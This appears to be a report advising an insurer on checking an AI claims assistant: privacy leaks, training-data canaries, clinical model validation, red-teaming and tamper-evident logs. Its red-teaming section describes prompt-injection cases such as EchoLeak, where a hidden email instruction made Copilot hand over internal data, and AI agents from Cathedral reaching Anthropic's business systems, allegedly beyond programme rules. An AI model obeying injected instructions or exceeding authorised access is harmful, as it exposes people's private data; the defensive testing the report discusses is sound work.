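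Counts from different studies are hard to compare for similar reasons. Researchers at Stony Brook University found that nine of 42 platforms (21%) leaked prompts word for word. The Davis study found a similar share, with four of 20 sites (20%) sending the exact prompt to another company. These were Kimi, whose page title reached Google's advertising system, and the three sites that used Clarity. The studies differ more on conversation titles. Half of the Stony Brook platforms (21 of 42) leaked them, but only four of the Davis sites sent prompt-based titles to outsiders. The Stony Brook team looked at more platforms, and less popular sites may leak more. Different rules about what counts as a title or an outsider could also explain the gap.

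Seven of the Davis sites offered a private or temporary chat. Jazlan and colleagues found that these modes substantially reduced tracking by third parties. Companies usually also promise not to keep conversations held in these modes, but the finding about tracking can't confirm that promise.

A browser recording shows data reaching the first server but not where it goes next. ChatGPT's page, for example, sent data to OpenAI's address in a format associated with Datadog, a monitoring company, but the researchers could not see from the browser whether OpenAI passed it on. A recording would also have missed the thefts that Dragos found, because they happened after the requests had reached the providers. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a breach at Fireworks AI, an inference provider, that exposed some chats from the AI assistant in Notion, a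 note-taking service. A browser recording would not have shown that breach either.

The insurer's technical staff could repeat the Davis test on the claims assistant in an afternoon, using tools built into an ordinary browser. The published results may not apply to it. Jazlan and colleagues ran one short conversation per site on consumer accounts, in Chrome, which blocked less tracking than some other browsers. A vendor may well remove advertising software from the version it sells to businesses.

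### Was the data used for training?

A canary link can't test a vendor's promise not to train on customers' content, because the vendor can train a model on a prompt without opening any links in it. The customer has to look for traces of its content in the trained model.

Older methods look for memorised text. The insurer could put a random nine-digit reference number into an invented report. When the next version of the model appears, the insurer gives it the sentence up to the number and measures the probability the model assigns to each digit. It then repeats this with 999 random numbers that it has never sent to anyone. The number from the report has only a one in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most likely by luck.

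A related method, called membership inference, needs no planted text. The customer checks whether the model predicts the text of the customer's real documents better than that of similar documents it can't have seen. Suitable documents for comparison are hard to find. If the unseen documents are newer or come from different hospitals, the model may predict them less well even if it wasn't trained on the customer's documents.

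Both methods can miss training that happened. Leading models are trained on around ten trillion tokens, and may retain no trace of a number that appeared only once in that data. Companies also train models through reinforcement learning, in which feedback rewards a model's better answers. This changes how the model tends to respond more than which facts it can reproduce.

In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), three Google researchers, propose a test for that kind of training. It plants a habit in the model, whereas older methods plant a fact. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and asks questions about them, with an instruction that links the marker to an odd pattern, such as a particular row of emojis. The auditor is more likely to give an answer a good rating if it contains the pattern. If the company trains on the documents along with the ratings,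 the new model should become slightly more likely to produce the pattern when the marker is present. If the company trains only on the questions, answers and ratings, the marker isn't in the training data, so the model can't learn the connection.

The auditor then takes new documents, adds the marker to a copy of each one, and calculates

*s* = average of [log *p*(pattern | document with marker) − log *p*(pattern | document without marker)]

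Here *p* is the probability that the model would produce the pattern at a fixed point in its answer. If the marker typically raises that probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, *s* is log 2, or about 0.69. If the marker makes no difference, *s* is zero.

Chen and colleagues tried this on two sets of documents, one for answering questions and one for summarising meetings. For each set they trained 100 small-scale models, 50 with the documents and 50 without. About 1% of the training examples were canaries. They set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 10% of the models trained without the documents. It then correctly flagged 67% of the models trained with the question-answering documents and 60% of those trained with the meeting documents. These figures are rough because there were so few models, and the researchers' range for the 67% is 33% to 77%.

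A 10% false alarm rate is high for an accusation of breach of contract. Half the models in the experiment had been trained on forbidden documents, so about 87% of the accusations on the first set were correct. If only one company in 20 trained on forbidden documents, about 26% of the same test's accusations would be correct.

An auditor outside the laboratory would face further problems. Chen and colleagues set their threshold using 50 models that they knew had not been trained on the marked data, but nobody outside OpenAI has 50 such copies of GPT-6 Astra. The auditor might instead test many similar markers that were never planted, and see whether the planted one stands out. The method also uses log probabilities, which some companies don't supply. Without them, the auditor has to ask the same questions many times and count how often the pattern appears.

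The 1% assumption matters most. Chen and colleagues argue that 1% is achievable because the datasets for this kind of training are small. One well-known early model used about 31,000 examples, so 310 canaries would be enough. But all 310 have to be in the data the provider selects for training. Suppose a provider has stored 100 million conversations, an auditor has contributed 1,000 of them, and the provider picks 31,000 at random. The auditor should expect 0.31 canaries in the training set, about a thousandth of what the experiment used. A clean result would then be no evidence that the provider had kept its customers' documents out of training.

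## Does the system work on the customer's own cases?

An insurer could confirm which model writes its summaries and where the medical reports go, and still not know how often the summaries are wrong. The vendor may quote an accuracy figure, but probably measured it on other organisations' documents. Local validation means measuring a purchased system's accuracy on the customer's own cases. Hospitals have published some of the most detailed examples.

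### How local validation works

In 2024 Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals based in Boston, tested software from Epic, a seller of electronic health record systems. The software predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the test.

Doctors define sepsis in several ways, so the team used three definitions. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of hospital visits under the broadest definition and 1.2% under the narrowest. A customer should define the outcome before seeing any results, or it may choose the definition that makes the system look best.

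**A fair test uses cases the vendor has not seen.** The hospitals had trained the model on about 250,000 of their own visits from early 2023. A model can do well on its training cases by learning quirks specific to them, so the team tested it on 198,494 later visits. A customer that can't wait for new cases can use past ones from its archive, provided the vendor never had them and the system receives only what staff knew at the time.

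A customer can test a system by running it silently, as the hospitals did with the sepsis model. Every 15 minutes it gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, which the hospitals stored but did not show to staff. If doctors had seen the scores, some would have ordered blood cultures and antibiotics in response. Two of the definitions of sepsis are partly based on those orders, so showing the scores could have made the model look more accurate than it was.

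**Customers can compare the predictions with what happened.** Researchers usually report the AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). This is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Boston result was 0.89 on the definition used in training, and 0.94 and 0.85 on the other two.

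The hospital also has to choose the score that triggers an alert, because nurses can't tell from a ranking alone when to act. With alerts at 9 or above, the model would have flagged 82.4% of the sepsis cases, using the definition of sepsis it was trained on. It would also have flagged about a fifth of all visits, and 11.4% of those flags would have been correct. The typical warning came 3.4 hours ahead.

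**Splitting results by group can show where a model performs worse.** The AUROC varied little by sex or race but much more by type of visit, falling to 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all visits were by emergency patients who went home, very few of whom had sepsis. The model could easily rank most of them below the sepsis cases, which raised the overall figure. The 0.75 is more relevant to a hospital that mainly wants warnings about admitted patients.

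### Why a true accuracy figure can mislead

A vendor can report a system's accuracy honestly and still leave a customer with the wrong expectation. Suppose a system flags 80% of ill patients (80% sensitivity) and leaves 90% of healthy patients unflagged (90% specificity). The table applies those figures to 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

| | A fifth of patients are ill | One in fifty is ill |
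|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 20 |
| Ill patients flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 160 of 240 (67%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |

In general, if a proportion *p* of patients are ill, the share of alerts that are right is

(sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

Staff at the first hospital would learn to trust the alerts. At the second, six out of seven alerts would be false, and staff might start ignoring them. Both hospitals would be using the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity. An insurer would face the same problem with a fraud-detection tool if the vendor had tested it on claims with an unusually large share of fraudulent ones.

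Sensitivity and specificity often change between sites too, because the patients, the equipment and the way staff record data differ. A customer therefore can't use the formula alone to work out its own figures from the vendor's.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

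The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, it missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) while flagging 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for about every 38 flagged stays.

Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had picked a low threshold that flagged many patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It also said that customers could see the full formula. In a longer version of the statement, quoted by TechTarget, Epic said doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

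Michigan's choice of threshold doesn't explain the model's poor results. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have caught even fewer than a third of the cases. Michigan's threshold was also within the range Epic suggested, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic's argument about tuning was stronger, since later results improved when hospitals trained a new version on their own data.

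The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, which was probably part of the problem. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so the score could rise too late for the warning to be useful. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had received treatment or tests. In a study of nine hospitals, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

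Some hospitals had better results. Dutta and colleagues cite a study that measured an AUROC of 0.83 and found that the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts. They warn that the hospital may have begun recording milder cases, which would also lower the death rate.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, Epic began work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so that study can't have been the original reason for the rebuild. Hospitals train the new version on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. For each system, they found the alert threshold that would catch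 60% of the sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, which the outside results broadly support. The new version also beat the old one at all four sites. But Michigan could not have used Epic's figure to set its threshold. If it had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

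The 60% also leaves out some patients. The model isn't reliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, a threshold that catches 60% of the other cases catches about 42% of the total.

These results may slightly overstate the model's performance, because doctors at the four systems could see the alerts during the study. All four systems had also tuned the model, so the results don't show how it performs untuned. The study didn't examine whether patients were more likely to survive. As of August 2025, Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

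Outside tests have matched Epic's figures for some of its other models but not all. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside validations. For the model that predicts when a patient's condition will worsen, the outside AUROC averaged 0.79, compared with Epic's 0.80. For the end-of-life care model, it averaged 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89. However, two of the three outside studies of the end-of-life model covered only cancer patients, and the third, of older adults in general, measured 0.82, so Epic's figure may have been accurate for the patients it tested.

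### Checking a system that writes text

Somebody has to compare the insurer's summary of a medical report with the report itself and decide which differences matter, because no later event shows whether the summary was right, whereas hospital records eventually show which patients met a definition of sepsis. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, are hard to check for the same reason, and several customers and outsiders have now tested them.

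UC Davis Health in California ran a two-month pilot of an AI scribe in 2024 before offering it more widely. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 31 doctors used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. The doctors found that 18% of the rated notes omitted information, 11.5% contained invented information, and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. If the unrated notes had such harmful errors at the same rate, about 400 of the 7,545 notes contained one.

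Filling in the rating form typically took 38 seconds, so a busy customer could copy the method. But the doctors were volunteers rating notes of their own visits, often hours later, and they may have forgotten things that the scribe also left out. The vendor could supply editing data for only 960 notes, and doctors had left 15% of those unchanged, either because the notes were good or because nobody had read them carefully.

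Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, gave three commercial scribes the same 142 consultations, most of them recordings or transcripts from existing research collections. One AI model searched the 565 resulting notes for errors. Two models then checked whether each important error could be refuted, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that were impossible because the consultations were by telephone. In another case, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That error could lead doctors to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

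The error rate depended heavily on how strict the review was. The team rechecked about a fifth of the notes, changing only the instructions to the reviewing model. The model accepted 9.3% of the suspected errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. As a result, the share of these notes counted as containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%. A vendor could therefore advertise a much lower error rate than its rival simply by using a stricter definition of an error.

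Human checks did not settle which standard was right. A doctor on the team agreed that 20 of 21 accepted errors were genuine, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. But both also judged every rejected error they saw to be genuine, so the strict count may miss many real mistakes, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a supposed error. The scribes had no access to patient records, which in many hospitals would have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

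An AI system's error rate also needs to be compared with how often staff make errors when they do the writing themselves. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026) describes an outpatient trial in which reviewers scored 18 pairs of notes. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes averaged 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough but slightly less accurate. Eighteen pairs are too few to reveal rare, dangerous errors.

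Ontario's experience shows that buyers can learn from even a very small test. The province had approved 20 AI scribe vendors for healthcare providers to buy from. In May 2026 its auditor general reported how all 20 performed on two simulated consultations. Every vendor's scribe made at least one mistake, according to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. Nine invented information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details. Two consultations are too few to reliably estimate any one vendor's error rate. But a scribe that made mistakes in only 10% of such notes would have an 81% chance of making none in two consultations, so 20 failures out of 20 suggest that mistakes were common.

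Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the tests covered an older generation of scribes and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. Newer products may well be better, but the province would have to test them to find out. Three months later, Fox and colleagues still found many errors in the three products they tested. A group of doctors writing in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* thought the purchasing agency's reliance on vendors' self-reports mattered more than the invented information. The auditor recommended that the government check whether vendors' test results were based on enough cases and represented Ontario's population, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*.

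The insurer could run its own test on 300 past medical reports. It would first write down what counts as an error, then have two people independently compare each summary with its report. If the vendor has promised in the contract that 98% of summaries will name the right illness, the insurer could complain only when it finds 11 or more that don't. A vendor that just meets the promise would then have about a 4% chance of being wrongly accused, while one whose true figure is 95% would have about an 89% chance of being caught.

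The insurer would learn much less about small groups from the same 300 reports. If 30 of the reports were handwritten and the assistant named the wrong illness in 5% of handwritten reports, the insurer would see no errors in that group about a fifth of the time. It should include extra reports from any group it is worried about, and give that group's result separately.

### Who checks

US hospitals report in the American Hospital Association's yearly survey whether they test their predictive models on their own data. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises a study of the 2023 answers. About 65% of hospitals used such models, and 61% of these hospitals had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government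 report, gives higher figures for 2024, when 71% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these hospitals, 82% checked accuracy, 74% checked bias and 79% checked the models after launch.

Most of the apparent improvement comes from a different way of counting. In both years the survey asked hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated, with answers ranging from "all" to "none". The 82% and 74% include hospitals that had checked only a few models, while the earlier 61% and 44% closely match the share that had checked all or most. Chang and colleagues report both measures for both years.

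| Check on the hospital's own data | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| After launch, at least a few models | Not asked | 79% |
| After launch, all or most models | Not asked | 58% |

The share of hospitals doing any checking barely changed, but those that did check covered more of their models. The question about whether hospitals used predictive models changed format between the years, which may explain some of the rise in use.

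Even these figures may overstate how much checking happens. One person answered for each hospital, only about half of hospitals replied in 2024, and the survey didn't ask how hospitals evaluated their systems. A hospital could report either a careful silent trial or a quick look at 50 records as an evaluation. In 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had checked accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether it had checked for bias.

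Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to check accuracy and bias than those that used outside developers' models, according to McDill. This is worrying because a hospital usually knows less about how an outside developer built and tested a model. But the hospitals that build models also tend to have more money and technical staff, which could explain the difference. Many hospitals use both kinds, and the survey covered all of a hospital's models together, so it can't show whether hospitals check outside developers' models less.

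A hospital's resources seem to affect whether it checks its models. In 2024, 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system had checked the accuracy of all or most of their models, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. An independent hospital may also have patients quite unlike those the vendor used for testing, and too few sepsis cases in a year to measure precisely, on its own, how accurate a model is for its patients.

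## What does adversarial testing by outsiders add?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave, to find its weaknesses. A hospital measuring a system's accuracy takes cases roughly as they come and counts the errors, whereas a red-team tester picks a harmful outcome and searches for any input that produces it. For the insurer, the outcome might be the claims assistant emailing a claimant's medical file to a stranger. Summarising 300 past reports perfectly wouldn't rule this out, because nobody wrote those reports to trick the assistant.

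### Testing the whole installation

The insurer's installation includes the model, its hidden instructions, the documents it can read, the accounts it can use and tools such as email. The same model can be fairly harmless in one installation and dangerous in another. A hostile document can do little more than spoil the summary if the assistant sees only the report a handler has just pasted in, but it might cause a leak if the assistant can also search every claim file and send email.

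Testers usually start by listing the documents the assistant reads that outsiders can write, such as doctors' reports and claimants' letters, and the actions it can take without a person's approval. They then set up a copy of the installation with the same permissions but invented claimants, and put a canary in one of the files so they can recognise a leak. They try one input after another, learning from each failure, until something works or they run out of time. Because a model's answers are partly random, they repeat any successful attack to see how often it works. Once the vendor repairs the flaw, they look for other ways to cause the same harm, since the repair may block only the input they reported.

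The weak point may be in software that neither the customer nor the model's developer wrote. Many assistants connect to other systems through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around this standard, including software from Amazon's cloud business. The firm didn't report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. It said fixes existed for the five flaws it had made public, but many of those it had reported privately still had none.

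### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, and can search a company's emails and files. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. In January 2025 Aim told Microsoft about a flaw that Aim later named EchoLeak. An outsider could make Copilot hand over internal data by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

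Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, found related problems in May, and had finished by 11 June, about five months after Aim's report. Adir Gruss, one of Aim's founders, called this very slow, but said the flaw was so new that Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and explain the problem to them. Novelty can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft took about as long, from August 2025 to January 2026, to fix a later flaw in the consumer version of Copilot, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

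Copilot gained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while the EchoLeak flaw was still unfixed. Microsoft announced the certificate on 25 March 2025 in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025), saying it gave customers additional assurance about how the company manages AI risks. It may well have, since the standard covers a company's procedures and Microsoft did have one for receiving and repairing flaws. But a customer who took the certificate to mean that Copilot was safe from data theft would have been wrong.

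Microsoft published its advisory on the day Aim published its research, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. By then customers had nothing left to do. An earlier public warning would have helped attackers, but without it customers had no reason to restrict what Copilot could read in the meantime. Gruss said Copilot's default settings had left most organisations exposed, though he knew of no evidence of attacks on them. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers, and the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists no known exploitation. This evidence is reassuring but incomplete, because the attack could hide the source of the instructions and victims might not have noticed it.

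Cloud companies used to disclose repaired flaws only if customers had to act, according to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024). In that post, Microsoft promised to publish critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install. If Aim had found EchoLeak two years earlier, before this promise, customers might never have heard of it. Vendors with no such policy may still not tell customers about flaws they have repaired.

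In May 2026 an auditor recertified Copilot and found no faults in its management system, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test*. The next month Microsoft disclosed another flaw, which the security company Varonis had found in Copilot's business search tool. One click on a link could have exposed an employee's emails, calendar and files. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although it scored a medium 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. As with EchoLeak, Microsoft fixed it before publication and found no sign of misuse. An AI-generated summary, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), describes another flaw that Varonis found and Microsoft fixed by August.

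This list doesn't show that Copilot is less secure than its rivals. Researchers have more reason to study a widely used product, and a small vendor may have no published flaws only because no one has looked for them.

### What a clean result means

Suppose testers try 300 times to make the claims assistant leak a file, and never succeed. If each attempt independently had a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^300. At *p* = 1%, this is

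0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If the true rate were 1% or more, the testers would therefore have had at most about a 5% chance of a clean result. Statisticians describe this as 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For *n* clean trials, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

| Trials without a leak | Highest leak rate still plausible | Leaks that rate would cause in a million uses |
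|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Red-team trials rarely meet the conditions for this calculation. Three hundred rewordings of one trick tend to succeed or fail together, so they may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent trials. The limit also applies only to inputs like the ones the testers tried. Testers choose inputs that might cause harm, but nearly all of the insurer's documents come from doctors and claimants who aren't attacking the system.

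A red team's success rate can therefore be far higher than the leak rate in ordinary use. Suppose the testers cause a leak in 30 of 300 attempts, or 10%. If one real document in 100,000 is hostile, and real attackers succeed as often as the testers did, a million documents would contain ten hostile ones and cause about one leak. The number of leaks could rise suddenly if a criminal decided to target the insurer.

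Tests that find no successful attack can also be too reassuring. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, testers who try it 300 times have only a 26% chance of seeing it succeed. A criminal who tries it in 5,000 emails has more than a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then use the same attack on the vendor's other customers.

The number of attempts therefore matters less than the testers' skill, the time they had and what they could see. Aim needed about three months to understand Copilot, so a two-week test that found nothing would have been weak evidence that Copilot had no flaw like EchoLeak. Results also go out of date when the model changes. Between Copilot's two certifications, Microsoft made GPT-5 the default and added Anthropic's Claude models as an option.

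A customer that can afford two separate testing teams can estimate the total number of flaws, including those both teams missed, the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and catching again. If each team finds ten flaws and nine are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 9, or about 11. If only two are the same, the estimate is 50. Both estimates are probably too low, because teams tend to find the same easy flaws.

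### Permission to test

Many vendors' terms restrict red-team testing, which looks to the vendor like an attack rather than the normal use that an accuracy test resembles. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy, for example, prohibited users from deliberately bypassing its safeguards to get harmful answers unless they had the company's permission. A customer that tests without permission could lose access to a system it depends on, and laws against unauthorised computer access may apply if the testers enter systems or accounts that aren't theirs.

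Vendors have sound reasons for some limits on outside testing. Customers often share the same computers, so a careless test could expose another customer's data or slow the service for everyone. A criminal caught breaking in can claim to be a researcher. If a researcher publishes a flaw before the vendor repairs it, attackers can use it. But criminals ignore the terms of service, so a broad ban on testing mainly deters people who would have reported what they found. It also gives vendors a way to punish embarrassing research.

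Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose three changes, borrowing heavily from software security:

- Researchers would follow agreed rules of conduct and report flaws in a standard format, so that vendors could reproduce and rank them more easily.
- Vendors would run disclosure programmes covering a broad range of flaws, with a legal "safe harbour", which is a promise not to take action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith.
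- A shared system would pass reports to every company that a flaw might affect, because an attack on one company's model often works on others.

EchoLeak illustrates the case for a shared system. Gruss thought that other companies' AI agents could have the same weakness, but Aim waited for Microsoft to fix the flaw before publishing. Under the proposal, those companies could have begun checking their own products months earlier. But telling more companies about an unfixed flaw also increases the risk of a leak.

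A safe harbour also needs someone to decide whether a researcher followed the rules. If the vendor decides, researchers may lose their protection just when they find something serious.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 a vendor and a group of testers disagreed publicly over a test run under such a programme. Cathedral, a security startup founded a few months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they got in through other companies' software. Anthropic hadn't commissioned the test, but *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral ran it under an Anthropic programme that authorises outsiders to look for flaws and report them.

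Cathedral said in a draft report, which the Washington Post reviewed, that the agents found a way into Anthropic's systems within 12 hours and reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report on the Post's story. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the models themselves.

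Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. Cathedral may have counted only the hours of the successful part, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

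The companies disagreed more sharply about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the risk to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. Detailed records of the agents' activity could settle much of the dispute, but Cathedral's report was still a draft and nobody had independently confirmed either account.

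Both companies had a stake in the story. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government agencies and businesses, and Anthropic was less than a month away from its stock market debut. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request and said the researchers had found a significant problem. In his view, managing the risks of outside software is hard for any company, but Anthropic could have done it better.

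A customer could not have found this weakness by questioning Claude, however many prompts it sent. But the insurer would need clear permission before testing its own vendor for similar weaknesses. The vendor can authorise tests of its own systems but may have no right to authorise tests of the inference provider's. The insurer should therefore get written agreement on which companies' systems the testers may enter, and use test accounts that contain only invented claimants. The agreement should also state when testers must stop, for instance as soon as they open one invented file, and how long the vendor has to repair a flaw before the insurer may tell others about it.

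An insurer that can't get permission can still reduce the damage an undiscovered flaw could do. Varonis advises companies to limit the content Copilot can search. If the claims assistant can open only the file a handler is working on, a flaw like EchoLeak would put one claimant's records at risk at a time, instead of everyone's.

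## What can logs and continuous monitoring show?

Suppose the insurer discovers in September that a letter it sent in March named the wrong illness. The doctor's report may have been wrong, the assistant may have misread it, or a claims handler may have added the mistake while editing. The insurer will want to know which happened and how many other letters are affected. It needs a record from March to find out, because the vendor may have changed the assistant since then, and testing it in September won't answer either question.

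### What a useful record contains

A log entry should hold enough to reconstruct what happened to one request.

| Item | Why the insurer might need it | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | To see whether the doctor's report already contained the mistake | The customer has the report; the vendor also has the hidden instructions it added |
| Output | To see what the assistant wrote before anyone edited it | Both |
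| Model version and settings | To see whether the errors began with an update | The vendor; the customer sees only what the vendor reports |
| Documents retrieved | To check whether the assistant opened another claimant's file | The vendor, and the customer if it stores the documents itself |
| Tools called | To check whether the assistant sent an email or changed a record | The vendor, and whoever runs the tool |
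| User | To find other letters by the same handler | The customer; the vendor may see only a shared account |
| Time | To match the entry with other records | Both |

### The vendor's log and the customer's own

Vendors' logs often leave out the conversation. Microsoft records who used its Copilot assistant, when and in which program, which files and emails Copilot opened, the model's name and version, and whether Microsoft detected an attack hidden in a file. But it logs the prompt and the answer only as identification numbers. Microsoft also leaves prompts and answers out of the audit log for agents that customers build with Copilot Studio, though it offers a separate product that tries to retrieve the text. The insurer could learn from the log alone that Copilot had opened a medical report, but not that it had named the wrong illness.

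A customer can keep its own log by sending every request through a gateway, a program on its own network that copies each request and answer. The log contains the exact words, and the vendor can't edit it later. However, the gateway can't record the hidden instructions the vendor adds, which model ran, or which other companies handled the request. If the assistant searches files in the vendor's cloud, those files may never pass through the gateway.

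A gateway also misses staff who go around it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects complaints from people who run AI systems. One workshop participant described not knowing who uses which systems, including on personal devices. Others had trouble combining logs from systems spread over many computers.

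The insurer can check the two logs against each other. If its gateway recorded 10,000 requests and the vendor's log has 9,990 entries, the vendor should be able to explain the ten missing entries.

### Hash chaining

A log is weak evidence if the company that keeps it could have rewritten it. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives the example of a regulator who asks, six months later, for proof that nobody has modified the log. Hash chaining can provide much of that proof.

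A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing one letter of the text gives a completely different code. In a chained log, the code for each entry depends on that entry and on the code before it:

code *n* = hash(entry *n*, code *n* − 1)

Suppose the log has 1,000 entries and the vendor changes entry 500 to hide an error. Code 500 no longer matches. If the vendor recalculates it, code 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end.

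A vendor that holds the whole log could recalculate all the codes from 500 onwards. The chain therefore protects the insurer only if somebody else holds a recent code. If the vendor sends the insurer its latest code every evening, it can't alter any earlier entry without producing a mismatch, though it could still alter an entry written that day before sending the code.

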